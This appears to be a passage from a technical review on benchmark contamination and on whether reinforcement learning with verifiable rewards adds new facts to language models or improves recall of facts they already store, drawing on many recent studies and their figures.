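A model that has memorised a solution can sometimes apply the same method when the numbers change. Huang and colleagues simulated this by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on problems with simple changes rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. A randomly chosen solved problem from the same subject raised it only to 62.4%, so most of the benefit came from seeing the original problem's solution. A capable model that had memorised the solution in training could benefit in a similar way, and testing it on altered versions would not reveal the memorisation. This may be what happened in the planted-contamination study where some of the advantage carried over to GSMPlus after GRPO.

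The same solution helped less after hard changes to the problems. With it as an example, Claude's score rose from 38.7% to 49.5%, but Claude got 27 problems wrong that it had solved without the example.

Training on altered problems can also remove the drop. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on altered versions it had got wrong, taken from 70% of their GSM8K templates. On templates it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.0% when the training versions were the hardest third, and to 72.9% when they were the easiest third. The model had learned something useful about this style of problem, but a leaked original problem could now go unnoticed because the altered version was easy for the model too.

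Developers have good reason to train on questions generated from templates, since a template supplies endless questions that a program can check, as RLVR requires. If a test puts fresh numbers into a template used in training, a correct answer shows that the model can repeat a known computation. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping whole templates out of training to test whether the model can do more. This requires a record of which templates the developer used, which outside auditors of a closed model do not have.

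## Why questions of fact weaken all three checks

Audits, time splits and altered versions are all meant to remove leaked answers from a generator while leaving its abilities intact. This can work for mathematics problems, because a model can be good at factoring without having seen the number 8,051. But a model can learn a person's date of birth only from text. If it never saw the date, it can only guess or infer something from related facts.

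### Questions with a missing fact

A derivable problem states everything a solver needs apart from general methods, while a knowledge-bound question leaves out a particular fact.

Many questions fall in between. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about who coaches the team that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. Answering it takes two facts and a step that joins them. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that identifies medical procedure code 57.95 by working down the classification, from the chapter to the codes between 57.0 and 57.99 and then to "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A model that knows the groups can rule out most descriptions, but the last step still requires knowing which description belongs to 57.95.

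Whether a question is knowledge-bound can also depend on the solver. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) presents Daily Oracle, a set of forecasting questions that a language model writes from daily news. One question is how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross. Astronomers calculate such paths years ahead, but a language model without tools would probably have to recall the number from its training data.

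Supplying a missing fact can show how much a question depends on it. When Dai and colleagues showed models the article behind each question, accuracy approached 90%. Without the article, three models whose training data ended before 2024 correctly answered 43% to 52% of that year's multiple-choice questions.

A verifier also cannot check a date of birth by calculation. It needs the date itself or a source in which to look it up. So when a verifier helps with a purely factual question, the generator cannot have derived the answer. The answer came from the generator's memory, from the verifier, or from a lucky guess that the verifier confirmed.

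### Exposure to the item and exposure to the fact

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines a leak as a benchmark's own test examples entering the training data, so that the score on them reflects recall instead of capability. This is item exposure. Fact exposure is broader and includes any training text that states the fact or lets a model infer it. For example, a biography that gives a person's year of birth exposes the fact without exposing the test item.

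The narrower definition works for comparing models' factual knowledge, but not for claiming that a verifier supplied the knowledge. For that claim, "uncontaminated" has to mean that the generator was never exposed to the fact. Nobody can search for every text that might imply a fact, so a reasonable measurable substitute is that the generator does no better on the question than a comparable model that cannot know the answer.

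### Audits find text, and facts have many texts

Suppose an auditor deletes every copy of the question "In which year was Marie Curie born?" from the training data. The year 1867 would still appear in biographies, school worksheets and museum pages in dozens of languages. The auditor could also delete every statement of the fact, including indirect ones such as her age when she died. A generator trained on the remaining data could only guess the year. This would test the verifier cleanly, but it wouldn't show what the generator had learned from ordinary text.

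Even an exact search of published training data shows only whether particular wording appears in it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the pretraining data of OLMo-2 for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. From each document they took up to three 14-word passages that no earlier committee document contained. They found a match for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 onwards. The latest document with a match was a statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff reported by the model's developers.

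The search dates the committee's text well but is less informative about its decisions. A newspaper can report a rate rise without repeating 14 consecutive words of the announcement. Arunkumar and colleagues caution that the model may have seen a passage in another form even if the search does not find it, and that a match may come from a news story that quotes the document.

Membership inference cannot reliably show whether a fact was in a model's training data. Among documents of the same type and year, the Min-K% detector distinguished training documents from others with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Even a perfect detector would show only whether the model was trained on a particular text, and the model could have learned the fact from a different one.

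### New questions about old facts

A time split uses the date of the question, which can be much later than the date of the fact. Zhang and colleagues wrote 94 multiple-choice questions from the 2026.01 edition of the International Patent Classification, which assigns codes to fields of technology. To test stored knowledge, they picked codes meant to be unchanged since the 2024.01 edition. DeepSeek-R1, whose training data is older than the 2026 edition, chose the right description for 64% of the codes, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Someone who dated these questions by their edition would count them as new and conclude that the model could not have recalled the answers.

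Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to benchmarks that only collect recent questions, and AntiLeakBench uses facts that changed instead. It takes them from Wikidata, a public database that stores claims as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. A program sorts the claims about each subject and relation by date, then keeps those whose object changed after the model's cutoff. Messi's team, for example, changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program drops cases in which the new object is the same as the old one, such as a player's return to a former club. Human checkers found about 97% of the answers correct.

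Dating a claim by its start date, when it became true, is much better than dating the question, but people may have known earlier that it would become true. An official who wins an election in November may take office in January, so a model with a December cutoff could have read who would take office next. Researchers should therefore use the date the fact first became public.

A fall in accuracy after the training cutoff is also hard to interpret on questions of fact. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, scored 66.8% on Daily Oracle's multiple-choice questions for 2022 and 51.6% on those for 2024. We would expect such a fall even if no test item had leaked, because the model's training data covered the events of 2022 but not those of 2024.

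The difficulty remains even when models are given the fact. AntiLeakBench supplies a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, yet scores still commonly dropped after the cutoff. Wu and colleagues interpret this as likely contamination. Dai and colleagues also saw accuracy decline when models had the source article, but attributed it to outdated representations inside the models. A third possibility is ordinary knowledge, because a model that already knows a fact can answer correctly even when it misreads the article.

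### How well a model can guess a new fact

Even when a fact is new, a generator may guess it, as the BioStudyBench results suggest. The usual chance level, such as 25% for four options, can be far too low an estimate of how often it guesses correctly.

The three models answered 43% to 52% of Daily Oracle's 2024 multiple-choice questions correctly, about twice the chance level, even though they could not have read about the events. On true-or-false questions from the same year, they scored 56% to 57%, close to chance. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wrong multiple-choice options, which a language model wrote, were often less likely than the right one. For example, one option for how much Apple's shares would have risen by the end of June 2024 was 149.5%, which a reader can rule out without any news from that year. If all questions were equally hard, a model that was right 43% of the time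 per try would score 89% using best-of-4 with an answer key.

AntiLeakBench has the same weakness in its multiple-choice format. In the question about Messi's team, the wrong options are his old club, "Unknown" and "Prime Minister of Romania". This matters little when the prompt includes the article, but it would invalidate a test of whether the model had learned which team he plays for.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured guessing with models trained only on text from before a fixed date. They asked the models whether US economic growth had exceeded 2% in given quarters between 2000 and 2024. Over all 100 quarters, a model with a 2011 cutoff reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is supposed to represent ignorance, but nearly half of those quarters came before its cutoff. On the 53 later quarters it scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.73, so the evidence that it could guess growth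 is weak.

Their second probe is stronger evidence that a model can score well without remembering the outcomes. The researchers named a date on which the committee had changed interest rates and asked for the direction. A series of models, none of which could have seen the outcomes in training, scored 0.79 on 31 such dates. The researchers could not identify the regularity behind this result, and repeating the last change of the previous year scored only 0.54. A modern model with the same score would appear to remember the decisions. The researchers therefore compare modern models with these memory-free ones on the same questions, and they draw no conclusion about memory from the interest-rate probe.

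In another set of controls, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tested two Qwen models on outcomes from after February 2026, later than either model's cutoff. The models ranked five companies by their future share returns. They scored 0.48 and 0.50, where a random order averages 0.5, as one would expect if nobody can guess share returns.

For court cases the scores were 0.71 and 0.65, which Zhang and Stadie attribute to precedents and procedural history that were available before the decision. But these numbers are not the share of cases the models got right. The score for one case is

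1 − (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability that the petitioner wins, and y is 1 if that happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who gives 50% for every case scores 0.75, which is better than both models. Low scores do not prove that the outcomes were impossible to guess either. A model that is always 90% confident and right 65% of the time also scores 0.71. To find out how guessable the cases are, one would need the share of correct predictions, compared with always backing the more common outcome.

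Questions written after the event can also reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so a program that generates questions from later news will rarely produce any about the company's performance, although forecasters could have faced many such questions before the shutdown. The paper also mentions a dataset whose questions had all been resolved by August 2024, which made at least 10% of them trivial. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and it was resolved by August 2024, the answer must be yes.

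In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to screen out guessable facts. They collected about 300 events from Wikipedia's yearly lists, and two people removed those that someone could have predicted. They also checked that a model could recall an event's exact date before testing whether it would withhold that date. Human screening helps, but the interest-rate probe shows that models can exploit regularities researchers do not recognize. Testing a model that cannot know the answers is safer where such a model exists.

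### Telling a model to forget

ExAnte shows that researchers cannot reliably use old facts by instructing the generator to ignore them. When prompted to assume a date one week before an event, GPT-4o still gave the event's exact date in 67.3% of cases. An explicit instruction to use no later information lowered this to 38.0%. When the assumed date was a year before the event, the two figures were 12.1% and 3.5%. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference between the one-week and one-year results, since there are fewer dates to choose from when the event is only a week away.

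Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that "use only information available before" a date worked better than "assume today is" that date, even though the two instructions mean the same thing. Placing instructions before the question also worked better than placing them after it. A verifier's gain measured this way would depend partly on how the prompt is phrased. A model that withholds a fact on its first try may also still produce it among 100 samples.

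### Altering a fact changes what the test measures

With a mathematics problem, researchers can change the numbers and calculate a new answer. Nobody can calculate a new year of birth.

| Change | New version | Expected answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What is Marie Curie's birth year? | 1867 | The same stored fact |
| Another person | In which year was Lise Meitner born? | 1878 | A different fact, probably rarer in the training text |
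| Invented person | In which year was Elna Torvik born? | None | Nothing the generator could have learned |
| Counterfactual | A passage says that Curie was born in 1877. In which year was she born? | 1877 | Whether the model follows the passage |

In the counterfactual version, the expected answer, 1877, is false. A model that gives the correct answer, 1867, fails the test, and a model that answers 1877 may just be good at following the prompt.

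Replacing one person in a question with another can change the gain from a verifier even when no test item has leaked. Suppose a generator gives the right year 99% of the time for Curie, 60% of the time for Meitner and 3% of the time for an obscure chemist. Using an answer key to pick the best of 100 answers then raises accuracy by about 1, 40 and 92 percentage points, respectively. Comparing gains on original and altered questions therefore cannot show whether an item leaked.

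### Controlling the fact itself

Researchers can instead control which facts the generator sees. For example, they can make up a thousand people, give each a random date of birth, and add the dates to the training data of one copy of a generator but not another. They then know how much exposure the first copy had to the dates, and that the second had none. Because the dates are random, a person's name gives no hint of their date of birth.

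Invented facts give a cleaner test than real ones, but the way a model learns them is less natural. A real fact usually appears in many texts over a long period of training, connected to other facts about the same person. A model may learn a fact less well, or less flexibly, from a few sentences planted near the end of training. The generator can also learn the general pattern of the dates, such as that they all fall in the twentieth century. To control for this, the second copy should train on a different set of invented people with dates drawn in the same way.

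A more drastic method removes names from the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names that a recognition program found with placeholders such as PERSON184, numbered separately in each document, and trained matching models on the original and anonymized text. With 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the ordinary model correctly answered 33.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, and the anonymized model answered 3.7%. When the prompt contained the relevant information, the anonymized model did better, with 45.6% against 38.9%, so it could still use facts it was given.

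The procedure itself causes some of that collapse. The system also replaces names in the test question, and a model cannot know where "PERSON1" was born if PERSON1 was someone different in every training document. The low score also does not show that the weights contain no facts about named people, because the recognition program missed 10% to 13% of name mentions, numbers and dates stayed in the text, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. In a verifier experiment, a generator that writes placeholders instead of names would fail many questions simply because it cannot write the answer.

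Counting takes less compute because it needs no new pretraining. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each question's subject and answer occur together in large text collections, using PopQA, a set of questions about people and things. They treated a fact as unseen if the count was zero and the model answered wrongly in three runs. A second group contained facts with high counts that the model also got wrong. These facts were probably in its training data, but it could not produce them. The two groups covered different relations, so that practice on one kind of question would not directly help with the other.

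As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the counts are only a proxy for exposure. Two names can appear on a page that never states how they are connected, and a text can state a fact using a nickname that the search misses. They studied Qwen3 models, whose full training data is not public, so the counts have to come from other collections. Three wrong answers are also weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact. A model that answers correctly 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and one that answers correctly 3% of the time has a 91% chance.

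Finally, researchers can give facts only to the verifier. If the generator's training data contains nothing about the invented people and the verifier has the list of their dates, any accuracy above chance must come from the list. Researchers must strictly limit what the verifier can return, because a written comment such as "too early by two years" conveys far more than a score of 0 or 1.

### What each combination predicts

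With these designs, researchers can vary the generator's and the verifier's knowledge separately. Suppose the invented dates of birth cover 100 years, or about 36,500 days, and a generator without the correct date is equally likely to guess any day. A verifier without the correct date scores each answer on its own, and its scores are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

| Generator | Verifier | One try | pass@100 | Best-of-100 |
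|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the date well | Has the date | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned the date well | Lacks it | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Half remembers it | Has the date | 3% | 95% | 95% |
| Half remembers it | Lacks it | 3% | 95% | 3% |
| Never saw it | Has the date | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Never saw it | Lacks it | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

Pass@100 depends only on the generator, so the verifier's knowledge doesn't affect it. That knowledge greatly affects best-of-100 when the generator has partly memorized the date. If the generator was never trained on the date, even a verifier with the complete list raises best-of-100 only to 0.3%.

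When a half-remembered date becomes a reliable answer, the generator and the verifier share the credit. Picking one day out of 36,500 takes about 15.2 bits of information. A generator that gives the right day 3% of the time supplies about 10.1 of them, and the verifier supplies the other 5.1, which is within the limit for choosing among 100 samples.

The predictions depend on the number of possible answers. If the question asks only for the year, best-of-100 with an answer key again succeeds 63% of the time through guessing. To measure how much of a gain comes from guessing, researchers can shuffle the key so that each person has someone else's year, run best-of-100 again, and count how often the output matches the shuffled key. A generator that guesses at random matches each key 63% of the time. One that gives the true year on 3% of tries matches the true key 95% of the time and the shuffled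 key about 63% of the time. With real people, researchers should swap years between people of the same period and profession, because otherwise the generator could rule out many of the false years.

A verifier without the fact can do better than the table suggests if it compares answers with one another. Suppose the generator gives the right day on 3% of tries and spreads its other guesses evenly over the remaining days. In 100 samples, the right day appears about three times, and hardly any other day appears twice. A program that picks the most common answer will be right about four times in five, even with no information about the person. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answers, so voting will often do worse than this. An experiment on factual recall should still include a majority vote, because a gain over single tries does not show that the verifier had the fact.

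The table also assumes that the verifier judges only complete answers. If it scores each digit as the generator writes it, a generator that tries every digit will always find an eight-digit date within 80 verdicts, even if it has never seen the date. Because RLVR can store the verdicts on its training questions, a fair test of whether it adds facts must include some people whose dates are never used in the reward.

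## Experiments on whether rewards add facts or bring out stored ones

The main experiments on rewards and factual recall use real facts, so the researchers do not know exactly what the generator had learned beforehand. They work around this by testing it on facts that are not in the training questions.

### When training and test share no facts

A researcher could use RLVR to train a model on the birthplaces of 5,000 people, then test it on the birthplaces of 5,000 others who are not in the verifier's answer key. If accuracy rises on the second group, the rewards cannot have supplied those answers, because no reward depended on them. The model must have drawn on knowledge it already had or become better at guessing.

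Rewards can improve a model's guessing by teaching it which answers are common. A model that learns to answer "London" more often will get more birthplaces right without knowing anything more about the people. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) measured how well common answers alone score by giving the most common answer to every question of the same type. Over 50 types of question, this earned an F1 score of only 5.1%. (F1 combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are given.) Common answers could matter more for questions with few possible answers, such as a person's religion.

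Training can also change how a model presents what it knows. It may start giving full names instead of vague ones, or answering questions it used to decline. Its score then rises even if it recalls no more than before.

The inference also fails if a training fact implies a test fact. For example, rewarding a model for correctly naming someone's mother also gives it information about who that woman's children are.

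*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) has the strictest separation between training rewards and real facts. Its models trained with reinforcement learning on questions about fictional worlds, which a program generated from templates, so no reward could have contained a real fact. The models then improved on real questions that require combining several facts. The paper attributes the gain to skill at combining facts, so the result does not show how rewards affect recall of a single fact.

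### Gains of about ten points, but none on SimpleQA

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied single facts in *Beyond Reasoning*. (This is a different Yang from the one who tested the pass@k curves.) They trained three models with GRPO, telling them to answer with one name or phrase and no reasoning. The verifier, a larger model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. It also marked the final tests.

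To keep the training and test facts separate, the researchers found the ten training questions most similar to each test question. For any pair with a similarity above 0.8, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether both questions asked for the same fact, and if so, they removed the test question. This removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA. The filter keeps test questions that share an answer with a training question but ask about a different subject, so training could still teach the models which answers are common. It can also miss pairs that ask for the same fact in different words if their similarity is below 0.8.

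The table gives accuracy in per cent. Fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce the reference answers.

| Benchmark | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Natural Questions | Fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| Natural Questions | GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | None | 63.5 | 54.9 | 49.4 |
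| TriviaQA | Fine-tuning | 62.4 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA | GRPO | 69.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| PopQA | None | 23.5 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| PopQA | Fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| PopQA | GRPO | 31.4 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | None | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | Fine-tuning | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| SimpleQA | GRPO | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

On the first three benchmarks, GRPO raised accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the mean of all 12 GRPO results here. Excluding SimpleQA raises that mean to 36%. The models also improved on one benchmark after training on another, again except where SimpleQA was involved.

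The verifier also had the answers to SimpleQA's training questions, but scores on SimpleQA changed by less than a point, which is within the noise for 2,192 questions. The models almost never answered SimpleQA questions correctly, so GRPO had few right answers to reinforce. SimpleQA's training set was smaller, with 2,000 questions against 10,000 for Natural Questions, but that can't fully explain the lack of improvement, since training on the larger sets didn't help with SimpleQA either.

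GRPO's gains on PopQA are less impressive than they look, because ordinary fine-tuning, which the researchers describe as failing to generalise, produced 73% to 96% of the same gain. PopQA asks about a small set of relations, such as a film's director or genre, so a model can learn what a typical answer looks like from a few thousand examples. This explains the results on Natural Questions less well, since fine-tuning gained at most 2.6 points there and GRPO at least 12.7.

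A majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained models brought only small gains, and increasing the number of samples to 64 did not help. Voting can recover a date that a model only sometimes gets right if its wrong answers vary, but these models evidently tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

### How much of the gain comes from the marking

The researchers checked the verifier against human markers on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The human markers accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a gain of 8 points. The verifier accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. Its gain was larger because it rejected 11 right answers from before training and only 5 from after.

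Yang and colleagues take the closer agreement after training as evidence that the model did not learn to trick the verifier into accepting wrong answers, which is known as reward hacking. That is reasonable, since the verifier accepted no answer that the human markers had rejected. But the closer agreement also inflates the measured gain. If the verifier's error rates were the same before and after training, the gains on Natural Questions would shrink by roughly a fifth. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, because a difference between two groups of 100 answers has a standard error of about 7 points.

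The team also tried an exact-match verifier, which rewards only answers that match a reference answer word for word. With this verifier, the gains on Natural Questions fell to between 1.4 and 3.7 points. Both verifiers used the same reference answers, so the facts in those answers cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the exact-match verifier rejecting many right answers, which left GRPO with fewer to reinforce.

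Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measure more clearly how much presentation matters. They used RLVR to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. They scored it by exact match and by a looser method in which another model first extracts the answer from the response.

| Benchmark | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted answer, before | Extracted answer, after |
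|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain on the first two benchmarks disappears when the wording around the answer no longer affects the score. The remaining 9.9 points on TriviaQA may come partly from overlap between training and test facts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the study does not separate better access to stored knowledge from exposure to facts in the training questions. The 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is probably less affected by such overlap because it comes from a different dataset. Ma and Hewitt did not see a consistent improvement in the model's reasoning, and often the trained model just stated the right answer sooner.

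A comparison across model sizes in Yang and colleagues' study is also hard to explain by recall alone. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 34.1% after GRPO, almost the same as the 72-billion-parameter version scored without it (34.6%). The small model may have stored many more facts than it normally produces. But GRPO also raised the large model's score to 49.6%, and gains this large across model sizes could partly come from learning what kind of answer the benchmark expects.

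### Answers that never appeared in 128 tries

Yang and colleagues next looked at test questions that the untrained models had answered wrongly with greedy decoding. For each question, they drew 128 random samples from the untrained model and counted the right answers. After GRPO, the models correctly answered about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 right answers in 128, and about 84% of those with 65 or more. They also answered 6% to 13% of the questions with no right answer in 128.

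None of these questions were in the training set, so the last figure could suggest that rewards had somehow added facts. But zero in 128 does not mean that the chance of a right answer was zero. The chance of seeing no right answer is (1 − p)^128, and this is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

A model with a 2.3% chance of answering correctly on each try would still fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would do so 28% of the time. Yang and colleagues make the same point and describe the answers as suppressed rather than absent.

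Marking errors could account for some of these recoveries too. If the untrained model always gave the right answer in a form that the verifier rejected, the count would be zero even though the model had stored the fact. GRPO would then only have to change the wording.

The pass@k curves support the idea that the untrained models could already produce most of the recovered answers. On Natural Questions, the trained models needed one or two tries to match what the untrained models achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 tries, the curves had nearly met, as proponents of the sharpening view of RLVR would expect.

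This shows that the generator could produce the answers, but not that it had stored them, because 256 tries also give it many chances to guess correctly. The gain at one try is better evidence of memory, because blind guessing would rarely produce the right answer on the first try.

The researchers also tested which training questions helped most. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data. Training only on these recovered 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 31% for the same number of questions that the model usually got right. The average reward on the hard questions rose steadily from near zero during training.

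With five samples per question and eight passes through the data, the model made 40 attempts at each question. An answer with a 1% chance per try would have a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 tries, even if the model didn't improve during training. GRPO reinforces a lucky guess just as it does a faint memory, so the rising reward doesn't show that the model had already stored those facts. The held-out gain is stronger evidence because it cannot come from storing lucky guesses about the training questions.

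### Training on facts with no recorded co-occurrence

Zhang and colleagues, who also wrote the patent-code questions, tried to separate training data from test data more thoroughly in a study first posted in November 2025 and later revised. They trained on the PopQA facts that they had classed as unseen and tested on the common ones that the model also got wrong. Qwen3-8B had 731 training questions and 208 test questions. The subject and answer of each training question never appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text, while those of each test question appear together more than 100 times.

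The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. Nearly half the test questions asked for composers, and the rest covered relations such as fathers, capitals and places of birth.

The researchers then compared several ways of training on the same 731 questions.

| Training method | Accuracy on the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.96% |
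| Fine-tuning once on the model's own right answers | 2.40% |
| The same, with new answers sampled throughout training | 9.62% |
| GRPO with answers sampled once at the start | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new answers sampled every pass | 7.69% |
| GRPO with new answers sampled before every update | 10.1% |

The last result is 21 right answers (95% interval about 7% to 15%), while fine-tuning on reference answers produced two. A larger Qwen3 model reached 7.05% with GRPO and 0.64% with fine-tuning. The gain seems to come from repeatedly training the model on its own current answers. Penalising wrong answers added little, since repeated fine-tuning on right answers did about as well as GRPO. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning on right answers was clearly worse than GRPO, but their models answered without reasoning.

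The starting score is 0% because the test uses only questions the model had got wrong. On another attempt, it would probably have got a few right. The weaker training methods' scores roughly indicate how many, and GRPO's lead over them is too large for the selection of questions alone to explain.

The co-occurrence counts are only a proxy for what Qwen3 had seen. This matters little for the training facts, because the rewards on them contained no answers to the test questions, whether or not the model had seen those facts before.

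An error on the test side matters more, because the researchers rely on the high counts to argue that the recovered facts were already in the model. PopQA includes questions such as who composed *America*. The word "America" surely appears near a composer's name in thousands of texts that never mention the piece, and requiring a high count favours such titles. Some of the 208 facts may therefore be much rarer in training text than their counts suggest.

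The reward also gave full marks to any response that contained an accepted answer, and responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long. If the test used the same rule, a model could raise its score by naming more candidates. The test set also includes 25 questions about occupations, religions, sports and countries, where a common answer is often right. Reporting the 21 right answers by relation, along with the number of candidates in each response, would show how much these two factors affected the score.

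The experiment is still good evidence that rewards can improve recall without supplying the facts, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from memory.

### Fewer refusals

Another possible explanation is that a trained model declines to answer less often. Tu and colleagues counted the questions models left unanswered in a factual test, and measured accuracy only on questions both the original and the trained models attempted. The number of questions differed between model families.

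| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers | 76 | 17.5% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

Almost all of the Qwen model's refusals disappeared, while its accuracy on the shared questions stayed the same. Suppose a model declines half of 1,000 questions and gets 17% of the rest right, or 85 correct answers. If training makes it attempt every question and it gets 8% of the additional ones right, its total rises to 125. Its overall accuracy goes from 8.5% to 12.5%, although it is no better at the questions it used to attempt.

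Rewards were not necessary for this change, because fine-tuning removed almost as many refusals. But fewer refusals cannot explain why DeepSeek-R1 was 7.1 points more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions that both attempted. The two are finished models whose training differs in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

A drop in refusals probably explains little of the gain in the two held-out experiments. Fine-tuning on answers also teaches a model to answer every question, yet it brought almost no improvement on Natural Questions or on Zhang and colleagues' test. Counting refusals before and after GRPO would test this more directly.

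### Bringing out facts without a reward

If rewards mostly improve access to stored facts, other methods that supply no answers should sometimes do the same. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues prompted models to work through a classification system step by step before choosing the description of a medical code. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 54.1% to 71.7%. DeepSeek-R1, which already tends to reason this way, improved only from 77.8% to 79.2%. The prompt contained no facts about the codes beyond the four answer options, so the additional correct answers came from the model's stored knowledge, perhaps helped by ruling out options.

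In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models store but fail to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the preceding text from the article. They counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

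GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but could not recall 25% to 33% of all the facts without first reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly.

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two storage tests, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge tests. This difference exaggerates the gap between stored and known facts. A model that passed each test independently 80% of the time would appear to store 96% of the facts but know only 41%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller than this. The finding that reasoning recovers facts is more convincing because it rests on the same four questions, asked with and without reasoning.

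### Choosing among 1,000 answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers a model can select from its own output with those an answer key can select from the same output. They put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. They trained it on different questions, so it could not have learned the test answers.

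| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer by greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Answer that the probe scores highest | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection with an answer key | 44.3% |

A perfect verifier added 23.1 points to greedy decoding, but the probe added only 2.5. For about a fifth of the questions, the right answer was among the 1,000 samples, but the probe could not pick it out. For these questions, the answer key supplied information that the researchers could not find in the generator. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the generator may have been guessing. Alternatively, it may have stored the facts in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

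The row with the reference answer added shows the opposite problem for best-of-N, which is that a verifier can't select a right answer that was never sampled. On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. When the researchers added the reference answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all the questions. The models apparently had information about those answers but almost never produced them. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 tries can still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, by the same calculation as before.

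In one case, a model had to name the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe scored that answer highest. The score could reflect stored knowledge about the bus or a sensible inference that a company called Volvo Buses probably makes a Volvo. Added answers come from a database and may differ in style from the model's own, so a good control would add a wrong name from the same database and measure how often the probe prefers it.

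### When a database supplies the candidates

El Hamdani and colleagues used a database, YAGO, to limit what a model could write. For each question, their system retrieved every answer that YAGO lists for the relation the question asks about. If the question is which teams Lionel Messi has played for, the list contains every team in the database that anyone has played for. The model could then write only tokens that continued a name on the list.

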